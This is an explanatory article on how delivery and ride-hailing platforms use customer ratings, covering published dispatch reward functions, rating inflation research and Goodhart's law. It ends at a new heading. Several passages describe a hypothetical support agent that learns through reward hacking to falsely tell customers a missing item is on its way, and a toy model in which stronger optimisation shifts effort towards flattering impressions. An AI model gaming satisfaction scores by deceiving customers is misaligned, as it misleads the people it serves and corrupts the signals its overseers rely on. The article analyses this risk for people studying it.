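# How Optimising for Customer Ratings Can Lead Delivery Platforms' AI to Game Satisfaction Scores

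## Where ratings enter a delivery platform's automated decisions

Delivery platforms are companies whose apps take customers' orders, pass them to restaurants or shops, and offer couriers the job of delivering them. Ride-hailing platforms similarly connect passengers with drivers. Afterwards the app usually asks the customer to rate the order or trip with one to five stars or a thumbs up or down. The company combines these ratings into satisfaction scores, such as a courier's average or the share of trips that earned five stars. Managers use these scores to judge workers and compare versions of their software, and some engineers now train artificial intelligence (AI) systems to maximise them.

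The company uses ratings to try to measure service value, which is how well the service met the customer's needs, including in ways the customer could not see when rating. A score can rise because the service improved, but also because the app stopped asking the people most likely to complain, or because a customer believed something false when rating. Gaming a satisfaction score means raising it by means that do not raise service value, whether or not anyone intends to. How far AI could do this on a delivery platform depends on where the software uses ratings. Much of the software uses them, but the dispatch systems that companies have described in print are not trained on ratings.

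### One late order

Suppose a customer orders a curry, rice and a dessert at 6:40 p.m. The app predicts delivery at 7:15. The bag arrives at 7:40, without the dessert.

The first automated decision was which courier to send. At DoorDash, the American food-delivery company, an optimisation program matches orders to couriers about every 20 seconds. It can also batch orders, giving one courier several on the same trip. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a learned component that adjusts this program. For each restaurant, the component uses the number of outstanding orders, the supply of couriers and the time couriers spend waiting to choose a multiplier between 0.8 and 1.2, which it applies to the program's weight on fast delivery. A low multiplier makes batching more likely. Suppose the multiplier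 was low that evening and the courier delivered another customer's order first.

Past ratings can affect this choice too. Under DoorDash's *DashPass Highly Rated Dashers Benefit Terms & Conditions*, eligible orders from some paying members get higher priority for highly rated couriers. To count as highly rated, a courier needs a customer rating of at least 4.7.

A separate model produced the 7:15 estimate. DoorDash defines arrival time as the time of the order plus how long the delivery takes, which depends on the restaurant, the courier and the company's own systems. The customer judges lateness against the estimate, so the same hour-long delivery would have counted as early if the app had predicted 7:45.

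At 7:45 the customer opens the support chat, where a language model may answer, and the platform decides whether to refund the dessert. The platform then asks for ratings. DoorDash customers can give the courier's service one to five stars and rate the restaurant "Didn't Like", "Liked" or "Loved". According to DoorDash's *Frequently Asked Questions*, those three choices replaced a five-star scale for restaurants. If the customer ignores the request, the courier's average doesn't change.

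Suppose the customer gives the courier one star. DoorDash's *Dasher Ratings Explained* sets a minimum average of 4.2 over the last 100 ratings, in a system that can lead to deactivation, the courier's removal from the app. One star instead of five would lower the average by 0.04 points. In this case the rating probably wouldn't count, because DoorDash automatically deletes ratings below five stars when batching made the delivery late. The rule protects couriers from blame for a decision the software made, but it would also delete a low rating that the customer gave for rudeness. The remaining ratings count towards an overall score that can give a courier priority access to high-paying orders, according to DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating*.

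A missing item can count against a restaurant even if no customer leaves a rating. According to *Unhealthy Store Operations Quality Rates*, DoorDash adds up missing items, incorrect items and avoidable cancellations. A restaurant risks reduced visibility in the app if the combined rate reaches 15%, and permanent deactivation at 25%. DoorDash's *Conviértete en el más aclamado* requires a restaurant with the "Most Loved" badge to keep a lifetime average rating of 4.5 and a rate of missing or incorrect items below 2%. DoorDash's *Road to Most Loved FAQs* says that a store's status does not change its place in search, but that stronger operations may help it appear more often.

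### From a rating to a reward

The customer's one-star rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. It reduces the delay, the dessert and the chat to a single number attached to a courier who may have caused none of them. A human manager can correct for this by reading the order's history, but a system that learns only from the rating cannot.

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more reward. The reward is simply the number that the system is trained to make as large as possible, and its designers choose how to calculate it. DoorDash's dispatch component works this way. Its action is the choice of multiplier. To gather training data, the company first had the software pick multipliers at random in 0.5% of its regions at a time, and recorded what followed. The reward for each decision,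 calculated once the deliveries are over, is

reward = − average of (α × delivery time + β × excess courier time)

across the deliveries in the region. Delivery time runs from order to drop-off. Excess courier time is the time from the courier's acceptance to drop-off, minus the direct journey from restaurant to customer. If the courier accepted the late order at 6:55 and the direct journey takes 15 minutes, the delivery time is 60 minutes and the excess is 30. Both pull the reward down. If batching in similar conditions keeps producing evenings like this one, training shifts the system towards higher multipliers. The dessert appears nowhere in the formula, and neither does the star.

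Many orders never receive a star rating, so designers who wanted to use ratings might build a reward model, which learns from past orders to predict customers' reactions. Its predictions would then serve as the reward, and every order would have a predicted rating, even if the customer never left one.

Reward hacking is a form of gaming in which a trained system earns high reward in a way its designers did not want. Suppose a support agent being trained on predicted star ratings handles the late order. It might try apologising, refunding the dessert, or falsely telling the customer that the dessert is on its way. If customers tend to rate the chat before they discover the truth, the false message earns as much reward as the refund, and training makes it more frequent even if nobody instructed the agent to lie.

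### Three ways a score becomes a target

Platforms can end up with gamed scores without training a model, for example through A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare the results. Suppose a team compares asking for a rating at the door with asking an hour later. Asking at the door gets better ratings because fewer people have opened the bag, so the managers keep it. After dozens of such decisions, the app may have drifted far towards collecting flattering ratings, even though every manager involved believed the higher ratings reflected better service.

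Platforms also judge workers by their scores. A courier who messages every customer to ask for five stars is gaming the score manually, because it affects their income.

The remaining way is to train a model on the score. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this at the Chinese delivery company Meituan with a support agent whose reward includes a simulated customer's satisfaction. This is the only case in which gaming requires machine learning. People devise the variants in an A/B test and choose the winner, and couriers work out their own tactics, but in training the algorithm searches for behaviour that raises the score and may settle on something no employee proposed or looked at.

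A company that removes stars from its training reward has therefore dealt with one of these routes and left the other two open.

### What the published dispatch systems reward

Dispatch, the matching of orders to couriers or passengers to drivers, is the best documented of the decisions around an order. The published dispatch systems do not maximise customer ratings.

Several of them reward money. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the system that Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, rolled out in 2021. A driver's reward is the dollar earnings from a ride, or zero while idle. From these the software estimates what a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn in the hours ahead. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to make $300 and another makes $150, the estimate for Oakland at 7 am is $225. The value of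 offering a particular ride to a particular driver is then

Δ = r + (1 − p)(γ^d V(s′) − V(s))

where r is the expected fare, p the probability of a cancellation, V(s) and V(s′) the expected future earnings at the driver's present position and at the destination, and γ^d a discount for a trip of duration d. Every few seconds an optimiser picks the set of matches with the highest total value. A modest fare to an airport that is short of drivers can beat a better one to a quiet suburb.

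Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off in blocks of time. An ordinary A/B test would have been unreliable because when the new software moves a driver, riders under the old software lose access to that driver too. Requests that found no driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations by 3%, while the share of completed rides with five stars rose by 1%. Ratings were among the results that supported the rollout, but the training never used them. Because nothing in the training favoured tricks that raise ratings, the rise in five-star rides is more believable as a sign of better service than it would be if the system had trained on stars.

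The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi has published more than anyone else. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispatcher that the company put into service. The dispatcher's reward is the trip fare, and DiDi judged the results by driver income, completed trips and the share of requests that drivers accepted. In a two-week test across five cities, driver income rose by an average of 1.3%, though all three measures fell in one of the smaller cities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the reliable gains at about 1% and attributes their small size to the strength of the matching software already in place.

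In *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach*, DiDi's engineers (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) use the price of orders as the reward when the goal is driver income, and shorter pickup distances when the goal is passenger experience. A nearby driver is part of a good trip, but this measure does not include the passenger's opinion of the trip.

The company's newest systems rely mainly on whether trips are completed. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes software that decides whether to delay a possible match in case a better one appears. Its hand-written reward gives +1 for a completed trip and subtracts a penalty for each kind of cancellation, with a larger penalty when the passenger cancels than when the driver does. It also makes small adjustments for waiting. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to reproduce matches that ended in completed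 trips, with cancellations, pickup time and revenue as further signals.

EXHOLD's successor comes closest to a reward model of customer satisfaction. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALIGN-HOLD* that nobody can set the weights by hand for every city and hour, because what people care about varies. They collected pairs of comparable decisions, one that led to a completed trip and one that did not. For example, the same order might go first to a driver who lets it pass and then to one who completes the ride. They trained a reward model to score the successful decision higher, and it ranked 84.5% of unseen pairs correctly. They then trained the dispatcher on the model's scores in a simulator. In a 28-day test in five Brazilian cities, covering about 100,000 requests a day, the rate of completed trips rose by 0.57% relative to EXHOLD, and passenger cancellations after a driver had accepted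 fell by 2.07%. The system now runs across DiDi's Brazilian market.

Trip completion may not be a good measure of passengers' experience. Some passengers cancel for unrelated reasons, such as a friend offering a lift. Zhang and colleagues address this at least partly by excluding from training cases where the outcome seems to have little to do with the match, but a frightening ride still counts as a success if the passenger completes it. They describe the score as a ranking signal, not a calibrated measure of satisfaction.

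Completed trips, fares and minutes are all proxies, and a system could in principle game any of them, but how it could do so depends on what it controls. EXHOLD and ALIGN-HOLD set how long to hold a match, and DoorDash's component selects one of five multipliers. Unlike these systems, a support agent can communicate with customers, so a satisfaction score is a riskier reward for a support chat than a completed trip is for a dispatcher.

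### What companies keep private

These papers cover systems that companies chose to describe, and they omit many details. Liu and colleagues rank EXHOLD's penalties without giving their sizes, and say that "business impact considerations" help set them. DiDi's 2022 formula includes a term for business penalties of any kind. In a two-week test, DoorDash found more batching and slightly less courier time, with no significant change in delivery time. The company also monitored "customer-experience quality" to check that it did not get worse, but Wu and colleagues do not say whether that includes ratings. DoorDash's terms for paying members do not specify how strongly a high rating influences the choice of courier.

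Companies rarely disclose the reward functions behind support chats, refunds, arrival estimates or the timing of rating requests, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether those functions include a satisfaction score.

None of the dispatch papers reports a trained system that deceived customers to get better ratings. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened on a delivery platform, because the experiments measured trips, income, cancellations and time, and their designers were not looking for deception.

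## What a star rating records and what it misses

A customer who gives a courier one star for a late curry has noticed some things about the order and missed others, decided who was to blame, chosen to leave a rating, and picked a score that might lead to less work for the courier. The rating can diverge from the value of the service at any of these steps. Economists have closely studied the decision to rate and the choice of score, mostly on marketplaces other than delivery apps. There is less evidence on what customers notice and whom they blame.

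### What customers notice and whom they blame

A customer can tell that the food is cold or the dessert is missing, but can't see how clean the kitchen is. Dirty chopping boards don't usually change the taste of a curry, and someone who falls ill the next day has probably already rated the order. Customers also struggle to check explanations, for example when the support chat blames the restaurant for a dessert that the courier dropped. Ratings may not reflect harm to other people at all. A courier who rides along the pavement to save four minutes can get five stars for speed from a customer who didn't see the risk to pedestrians.

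Even when customers can see a problem, they often have to guess who caused it. The marketing firm Zion & Zion surveyed people who had ordered through delivery apps. According to Restaurant Business, 36.9% of the dissatisfied customers blamed the delivery service for a late order, and just over half blamed the restaurant when a dish was missing or wrong. The trade magazine Hospitality Technology puts the share who blamed both the restaurant and the app at 61.7% overall, and 71.8% when the food arrived at the wrong temperature. Restaurant Dive reported that 17% of consumers had posted a negative restaurant review linked to a poor delivery.

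These surveys recorded whom people blamed but didn't establish who was at fault, so we can't use them to work out how often customers blame the wrong party. But a restaurant can lose stars for a courier's journey it didn't control. DoorDash's separate ratings for couriers and restaurants help only if customers divide the blame correctly, and neither rating covers the dispatch software.

### How price colours the verdict

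The same meal can earn a lower rating when its price rises. Luca and Reshef (2021), in *The Effect of Price on Firm Reputation*, examined daily menu prices and ratings on a large rating and ordering platform and found that a 1% price increase lowered a restaurant's average rating by 3% to 5%. A restaurant averaging 4.0 stars would lose 0.12 to 0.20 stars with no change in the food.

Johnen and Ng (2023), in *Ratings & Reciprocity*, offer an explanation: customers treat a good deal as a kindness and return it with a good rating. In their model a customer leaves a good rating if

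(κq − p)Δ − e ≥ 0

where q is the quality of the product in money terms, p is its price, κ is the share of that value which customers think the seller may fairly keep, Δ is the pleasure of returning a kindness, and e is the effort of rating. Suppose κ is 0.8 and both Δ and e are 1. A restaurant whose curry is worth $20 to customers gets good ratings at any price up to $15. A restaurant whose curry is worth only $15 gets equally good ratings if it charges $11 or less.

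The worse restaurant can therefore sell cheaply at first, collect good ratings, and raise its price for the customers whom those ratings attract. Johnen and Ng call this ratings harvesting. The early customers benefit from the discount, so their ratings are sincere. But later customers pay more and learn less about the food from the stars than they might suppose. Making it easier to rate can make this worse. If e falls to 0.5, the worse restaurant can charge $11.50 and still get its good rating. Harvesting then requires a smaller discount, so more sellers of poor food find it worthwhile. Customers leave more ratings, but those ratings are less informative about quality. Johnen and Ng derive this result in a theoretical model with one seller and two periods, and show that it also holds in several extensions, including competition between sellers.

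### Who bothers to rate

Satisfied customers are much more likely than dissatisfied ones to leave a rating, at least on eBay. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimate that an eBay buyer has a baseline 74% chance of leaving a rating after a good experience and a 7% chance after a bad one. They did not observe the experiences directly, but found the values that made their model of buyers best reproduce the ratings in eBay's records.

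Suppose 80 of a seller's 100 buyers have a good experience and 20 have a bad one. At these rates, about 59 of the happy buyers leave a positive rating and only one or two of the unhappy buyers leave a negative one, so the seller's record is more than 97% positive.

Other people's ratings also affect how a buyer rates a seller. Hui and colleagues identified negative ratings that buyers had left by mistake and later withdrew. They looked at purchases made before such a mistake but rated after it. These were about one percentage point more likely to receive a negative rating than purchases both made and rated beforehand, a large increase given that only about 2.6% of all ratings are neutral or negative. The mistaken rating could not have led the seller to provide worse service on these sales, because they were already complete. Buyers who rate late may be more critical than those who rate promptly,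 which could explain some of the difference, but a separate comparison with sellers who never received a mistaken rating found an effect in the same direction.

### Lower standards on a freelance marketplace

A customer who leaves a rating may still pick a score that doesn't match their opinion. The best evidence comes from a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) found that the share of jobs receiving five stars there rose from 33% to 85%. They describe this as a six-year rise, although the records they chart run from 2007 to 2016. Over that period the average score rose from 3.74 to 4.85. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces they could get data on, including one that assigns a nearby provider to each customer, as delivery apps do.

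Higher scores could mean that employers were happier, perhaps because freelancers had become better at the work or the bad ones had left. They could also reflect rating inflation, in which employers apply lower standards without being more satisfied. To tell the two apart, Filippas and colleagues needed another measure of satisfaction that employers had less reason to inflate.

In April 2013, the platform began asking employers privately whether they would hire the same freelancer again for a similar project, and told them that neither the freelancer nor other employers would see the answer. About 15% of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not", yet fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who said they would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28.4% publicly gave four or more stars. Almost no employers publicly criticised a freelancer they had praised privately.

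In June 2014 the private question changed to a scale from 0 to 10, so Filippas and colleagues could track both scores for the same jobs. Over the next nine months the average private score fell while the average public score rose slightly. Growing satisfaction probably doesn't explain this pattern.

The private scores came too late to explain most of the rise, which was fastest in 2007. For the longer history Filippas and colleagues turned to the comments that employers wrote beside their stars. They took 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter and trained a model to predict each one's star rating from its words. The model thus learned what a given comment was worth in stars at the beginning. They then used it to score later comments by the original standard. The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the average that the comments implied rose only to 4.25. The share of the rise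 that comes from lower standards is therefore

(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%

Training the model on a larger sample from later years reduced the estimate to 56.6%. In a simpler check without a model, Filippas and colleagues found 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from 2008 and 2015. The later sentence came with 0.11 more stars on average, which is 52.3% of the total rise between those years. For example, Filippas, Horton and Golden's 2020 revision of *Reputation Inflation* reports that employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

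Filippas and colleagues treat their estimates from comments as lower bounds, because employers' language may have inflated too. But there is also a bias in the other direction, because comments are an imprecise guide to satisfaction, and a model that learns from imprecise data tends to make predictions close to the average in that data. If employers really had become much happier, the model would have picked up only part of the improvement, and the rest would have looked like inflation. The first version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise to lower standards. "Over half" is a good estimate, but not a guaranteed minimum. The evidence that inflation exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size, because the private scores do not depend on the model of comments.

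### What happened when private scores counted

Employers on this platform gave different reasons for being more honest in private. In a survey, 20% said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback, and others said they did not want to harm the freelancer. A freelancer could not answer a bad rating with another, because the platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, but could still complain or refuse to work for the employer again.

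In March 2015 the platform began showing the average of the private scores on each freelancer's profile. To protect employers, it updated the average only after five new scores had arrived, so a freelancer usually could not work out who had given which. The change helps to separate fear from sympathy, because employers worried only about an angry freelancer had little reason to behave differently, while those who felt bad about damaging someone's prospects now had a reason to be generous.

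Private scores began to rise immediately, while the scores that a model predicted from employers' written comments hardly moved. The gap between the two widened by 0.13 points, about 8% of its standard deviation. This increase was small, but the gap kept growing by about 0.011 points a month. At that rate, the average private score would reach the top of the scale in about seven years, although private scores might slow as they approach the maximum, as public scores did.

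The platform changed the rule for everyone at once, leaving no group of employers under the old rule for comparison. The case for inflation therefore depends on the comments having stayed flat. Filippas and colleagues read the rise in scores as evidence of guilt, since it happened even though employers' identities were hidden. In their 2020 revision, they suggest that freelancers may instead have started telling employers how much the private scores now mattered. Under either explanation, anonymity did not prevent inflation once the scores affected freelancers' livelihoods.

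This is awkward for any platform that wants to act on its ratings. Employers answered most candidly when their answers had no consequences, but a delivery company attaches consequences to every rating when it uses stars to rank or remove couriers.

### Why low scores become rare

Filippas and colleagues built a model to explain why ratings keep climbing instead of settling at a generous but stable level. An employer who receives bad work gets some benefit, b, from reporting it honestly. A bad rating also reduces the freelancer's future pay by an amount Δw, and the employer feels some fraction c of that loss as guilt or as trouble from the freelancer. The employer gives a false good rating if

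b ≤ c × Δw

Employers differ in c, so some lie sooner than others.

The proposed spiral works through the harm a low rating does to a freelancer. When scores are spread out, three stars is an ordinary result. Once nearly everyone has five, three stars marks a freelancer as one of the worst on the site and loses them more work. More employers then avoid giving three stars, which makes the rating rarer and still more damaging. On a delivery platform, a customer might once have given four stars for a decent delivery with the napkins missing. If four stars starts to look like a complaint, the same customer may give five.

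However, in the basic model's equations, inflation slows and levels off instead of producing this spiral, because the incentive to lie weakens as more employers lie. The 2020 revision illustrates the model with a market in which half the freelancers do good work 80% of the time and the other half do so 20% of the time. If all employers report honestly, a bad rating reduces a freelancer's expected pay by 0.36, on a scale where one successful job is worth 1. If almost all of them hide bad work, the loss is only about 0.18, because a good rating no longer proves much and employers pay less for it. The actual scores followed a similar pattern, rising fastest in 2007 and then flattening.

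An extension of the model in the 2020 revision comes closer to describing the spiral. It adds disastrous work, which employers always report honestly. As employers become more lenient about work that is merely poor, disasters account for more of the remaining bad ratings, and a freelancer who receives a bad rating earns less afterwards. Whether the pay gap between good and bad ratings also widens depends on the model's parameter values. Rare low scores plausibly do more harm, but this is the least directly tested part of the explanation. There is much stronger evidence that raters become more generous when their scores have consequences.

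The model also predicts that ratings should inflate most where people would feel guilty about giving a low one. A low rating can cost an individual worker income, whereas people have little reason to feel guilty about rating a film or a packaged product poorly. Couriers' ratings should therefore inflate more than restaurants'. Ride-hailing fits the prediction, since nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 had five stars, but a single snapshot cannot show how much of that share came from falling standards.

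### Why ratings can still identify good sellers

Ratings still have some use. Hui and colleagues used their model to estimate how quickly buyers could learn whether a new eBay seller was good, given that unhappy buyers mostly stay silent. Some of the inputs came from a 2022 survey of 1,000 regular online shoppers in the United States. On average, respondents thought that 69% of new sellers were high quality, that a high-quality seller provides a good experience 88% of the time, and that a lower-quality seller does so 49% of the time. The other inputs came from eBay's records of sellers who first listed something in March 2011.

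In the model, buyers are more likely to leave a rating when the purchase has changed their opinion of the seller. For a seller's first sale, this raises the chance of a rating to about 77% after a good experience and 19% after a bad one. A missing rating is therefore evidence against the seller, and one unrated first sale reduces the probability that the seller is of high quality from 69% to about 56%. When missing ratings are counted along with stars, the model identifies the seller's type correctly 95% of the time after 25 sales, which bring about 17 ratings. Assuming that every seller was good would be right 69% of the time.

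The result depends on the generous assumptions that there are only two types of seller and that each type's quality stays the same. It also requires buyers to know that unhappy people rarely leave ratings, and to see exactly which sales went unrated. But most shoppers see only an average and a count. The platform sees every order, so a delivery company's software could come closer to meeting that requirement than its customers can.

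The eBay result is compatible with rating inflation partly because the two studies make different comparisons. Hui and colleagues compare sellers under a fixed rating standard, while Filippas and colleagues examine how that standard changes over the years. If every courier's average rises by 0.2 stars because customers have become more lenient, the best couriers can still have the highest averages. But a manager who compares this year's average with last year's would see a rise even though service had not improved.

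Averaging also helps. Filippas and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in individual scores had nothing to do with which freelancer did the work. Assuming that freelancers' abilities remained equally spread out, this noise grew from 32% of the variation in 2007 to 70% in 2016. A single score had become a poor guide. But random errors partly cancel in an average, and the noise in an average of 25 scores is only one twenty-fifth as large. Taking the 2016 figure at face value, noise would make up

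(0.70 / 25) / (0.30 + 0.70 / 25) ≈ 9%

of the variation between freelancers' averages. Those averages would still separate good freelancers from bad ones fairly well, at least until nearly everyone reached the maximum.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all customers share. In the eBay model, a high-quality seller is one who usually gives buyers what they judge to be a good experience. A restaurant with delicious food and a filthy kitchen would count as high quality, and 25 more ratings would only make that estimate more certain. The same applies to a support agent that gives every customer the same believable but false explanation for a missing dessert.

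## Why a higher score can stop meaning better service

Customers can't see a restaurant's kitchen, but their ratings may still be a clue to how clean it is. If cooks who care about the food also tend to scrub the chopping boards, highly rated restaurants will have cleaner kitchens on average. That link can weaken once the platform rewards restaurants for their ratings. An owner with a spare hour can clean the fridge or write thank-you notes to put in the bags. If notes earn more stars, some restaurants will raise their ratings with notes alone, and a high rating will become a poorer guide to hygiene even if every customer rates honestly.

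This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. That form is too strong, because some targets keep working. The law by itself also doesn't predict which targets will fail or how badly.

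### Effort follows the reward

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, describes a mechanism involving a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the worker had only one task, paying more for measured results would usually produce more of the work the employer wanted. With several tasks, the worker compares what a little more effort on each would earn. When the pay for the measured task rises, the worker puts more effort into it and takes some of that effort from the tasks that pay nothing extra.

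In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity or clear writing. A courier paid for speed and star ratings faces a similar choice at the restaurant, because taking a minute to check the bag for the dessert delays the delivery.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well. This applies only if the tasks compete for the worker's effort, because otherwise rewarding one need not harm the other. The worker must also be willing to do a reasonable amount of the unmeasured task without extra pay, as a courier might check the bag out of pride or habit.

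The second condition is harder to meet with software. DoorDash's dispatch component has no pride or habits to make up for what its reward leaves out. A language model starts with habits from earlier training, such as giving accurate answers, but further training on a satisfaction score could weaken them if other behaviour scores better.

### A worked illustration

A small model shows how the same target can help at first and then do harm. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates from any platform.

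Suppose a support agent can do two things. It can solve the customer's problem, in an amount q, or work on making a good impression, in an amount m, for example with confident reassurance. Customers respond to both:

score = 0.6q + 0.8m

Impression-making has a cost that customers don't notice when rating. Someone who believes that the dessert is on its way may stay at home waiting for it instead of claiming a refund. Each unit of m therefore reduces service value by half a unit:

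service value = q − 0.5m

The constraint q² + m² ≤ B² limits the agent's total effort. A larger B represents stronger optimisation, such as longer training or a search through more possible replies. Real help is also limited, to q ≤ 0.6, because the agent can issue refunds but can't cook another dessert.

Without that last limit, the possible combinations of q and m would form a quarter circle of radius B. The score would be highest when q and m are in the same proportion as their weights, 0.6 and 0.8. Since √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, the best choice would be q = 0.6B and m = 0.8B, giving a score of 0.36B + 0.64B = B.

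At B = 0.5, the agent chooses q = 0.3 and m = 0.4. The score is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, and service value is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Doubling B to 1 doubles all four values, so the agent chooses q = 0.6 and m = 0.8, the score is 1.0, and service value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

At B = 2 the same rule would require q = 1.2, which is impossible. The agent stays at q = 0.6 and puts all its remaining effort into impressions, so m = √(4 − 0.36) ≈ 1.91. The score rises to 0.36 + 1.53 = 1.89, while service value falls to 0.6 − 0.95 = −0.35, which means the customer would have been better off without the agent.

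| Effort limit B | Real help q | Impression-making m | Best score | Service value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.91 | 1.89 | −0.35 |

Service value starts to fall after B = 1, where real help reaches its limit, and is back to zero by about B = 1.34, although the score is still climbing. A company that had tested the agent only at B = 0.5 and B = 1 would have no warning of this, because service value was one-fifth of the score in both tests. The company might therefore expect a score of 1.89 to come with a service value of about 0.38.

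Without the limit on q, the result depends on how much harm impression-making does. If each unit costs c instead of 0.5, service value at the best score is

0.6B − c(0.8B) = B(0.6 − 0.8c)

Service value increases with B as long as c is below 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. At the original c of 0.5, service value is 0.2B, so doubling B from 1 to 2 would raise it from 0.2 to 0.4. If c were 0.9, more pressure would make the service worse from the start.

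A flawed score can therefore be a useful target, though a wasteful one. An agent that put all its effort into real help would produce a service value of B, five times as much as the agent that maximises the score. With the limit in place, if creating good impressions harms service at all, extra pressure eventually makes service worse, because impressions are the only thing left to increase. Real services rarely have such a sharp limit, but the balance still shifts towards flattery when further improvements become steadily harder and flattery doesn't.

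### When 4.9 stars are better than 5.0

Service gets worse in the illustration, but a score can also lose its meaning while every seller's quality stays the same. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models a marketplace where sellers can buy fake reviews and the platform gives a bonus for a high rating. Under some conditions in the model, sellers showing 4.9 stars are better on average than those showing 5.0.

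Each seller in the model is of either high or low quality and has an honest rating, the one it would show without manipulation. It can pay to show a higher one. A seller with honest rating a that displays rating z receives

r(z) + ρD(μ(z)) − κC(a, z)

Here μ(z) is the share of high-quality sellers among those displaying z, which Nguyen calls the rating's credibility. Buyers know that manipulation happens and estimate this share correctly. ρD(μ(z)) is the seller's gain from buyers' confidence, and r(z) is a separate reward for the rating itself, such as a badge or a better place in the listings. The last term is the cost of manipulation, which varies between sellers.

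A 5.0 rating can become less credible than a 4.9 only if the platform gives sellers an extra reward for the higher number. Cheap fake reviews alone are not enough. Without that reward, sellers who buy reviews would stop at 4.9 if buyers trusted it more, since it also costs less to reach. Only honest sellers would then have a 5.0, so it would again be the more credible rating. With the reward, sellers can keep benefiting from a 5.0 even after buyers have learned to distrust it.

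Nguyen gives an example with seven possible ratings, from 4.4 to 5.0, and equal numbers of high- and low-quality sellers. Any average that rounds to 5.0 is displayed as 5.0. To reach that rating, a seller whose real reviews average 4.9 needs one fake five-star review for each real one, and a seller whose real reviews average 4.4 needs eleven for each real one. If nobody cheated, 83% of sellers rated 5.0 and 81% of those rated 4.9 would be high-quality.

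Now the platform adds a bonus for displaying 5.0, worth twice what a seller would gain if buyers went from being certain it is bad to being certain it is good. About half of all sellers then display 5.0, and only 65% of those are high quality. About 3% of all sellers still display 4.9, and 80% of those are high quality. In the computed solutions, a 4.9 first becomes a better sign of quality than a 5.0 when the bonus is about a third of this size.

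Fixed thresholds lower on the scale can have the same effect. When Nguyen moved the bonus to every rating of 4.8 or above, 32% of sellers at 4.8 were high-quality, compared with 52% at 4.7. But fewer than one seller in 50,000 still displayed 4.7, so buyers could almost never use this difference.

This is why Nguyen separates the credibility of one rating from the usefulness of the whole system. For buyers whose costs of purchasing are spread evenly, the benefit of seeing ratings is

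½ × Σ m(z)(μ(z) − π)²

where m(z) is the share of sellers displaying z and π is the share of high-quality sellers overall. Ratings help when they move buyers' estimates away from the overall average, and a rare rating counts for little however informative it is. In the example, this benefit falls from 0.028 with no bonus to 0.024 with a bonus of 2 and 0.005 with a bonus of 16. At a bonus of 100 it is about 0.0000015. By then 99.998% of sellers display 5.0, and a five-star seller is no more likely to be good than one picked at random. The few sellers left at 4.9 are still 81% high quality.

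Nguyen proves that, once the bonus for the top rating is large enough, raising it further makes ratings less useful for every decision a buyer might face. Where the model has more than one possible outcome, the proof compares outcomes of the same kind. It treats a larger bonus as random relabelling. Suppose 70% of sellers with an honest 4.6 keep that label under one bonus and 40% keep it under a larger one. Anyone could reproduce the second set of ratings from the first by randomly keeping four in every seven 4.6 labels and changing the rest to 5.0. This erases distinctions and adds no information about quality. Buyers can learn to discount five stars, but they can't work out which five-star sellers had an honest 4.6.

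Making buyers more responsive to credibility doesn't necessarily help. When Nguyen more than doubled the weight on buyers' confidence, the gap between 4.9 and 5.0 almost vanished, but mainly because sellers with lower honest ratings now paid to reach 4.9.

The results depend on several assumptions:

- Higher honest ratings are better evidence of quality to begin with.
- Quality and prices are fixed, so a bonus can't encourage a seller to improve.
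- Sellers can only raise their own ratings, and can't attack competitors.
- Buyers see the score but not the number of reviews or their history.
- Among sellers with the same honest rating, good and bad ones face the same costs and rewards for cheating.

The last assumption is the most important because it means that when sellers move from 4.7 to a higher rating, the same share of good and bad ones leaves, so those who remain are as good on average as before. If bad sellers were quicker to cheat, leaving would be evidence of a seller's quality, and the general proof would no longer hold. The assumption that quality is fixed also matters in practice, since platforms often justify badges by saying they give sellers a reason to improve.

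Nguyen chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from a real platform. Earlier research found that purchases can peak at ratings slightly below perfect, but Nguyen notes that prices, placement and the number of reviews could also explain this. In the model, rewards do not always undermine high ratings. When the reward rose by equal steps along the scale, higher ratings stayed more credible at all seven step sizes Nguyen tried.

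For delivery platforms, the model is a reason to check what happens around a cut-off, such as the 4.7 rating DoorDash requires of highly rated couriers, but it isn't evidence that couriers at 4.6 are better than those at 4.7. Fake reviews can crowd scores together at the top, but rating inflation can do the same without any cheating.

### The air conditioner with 4.7 stars

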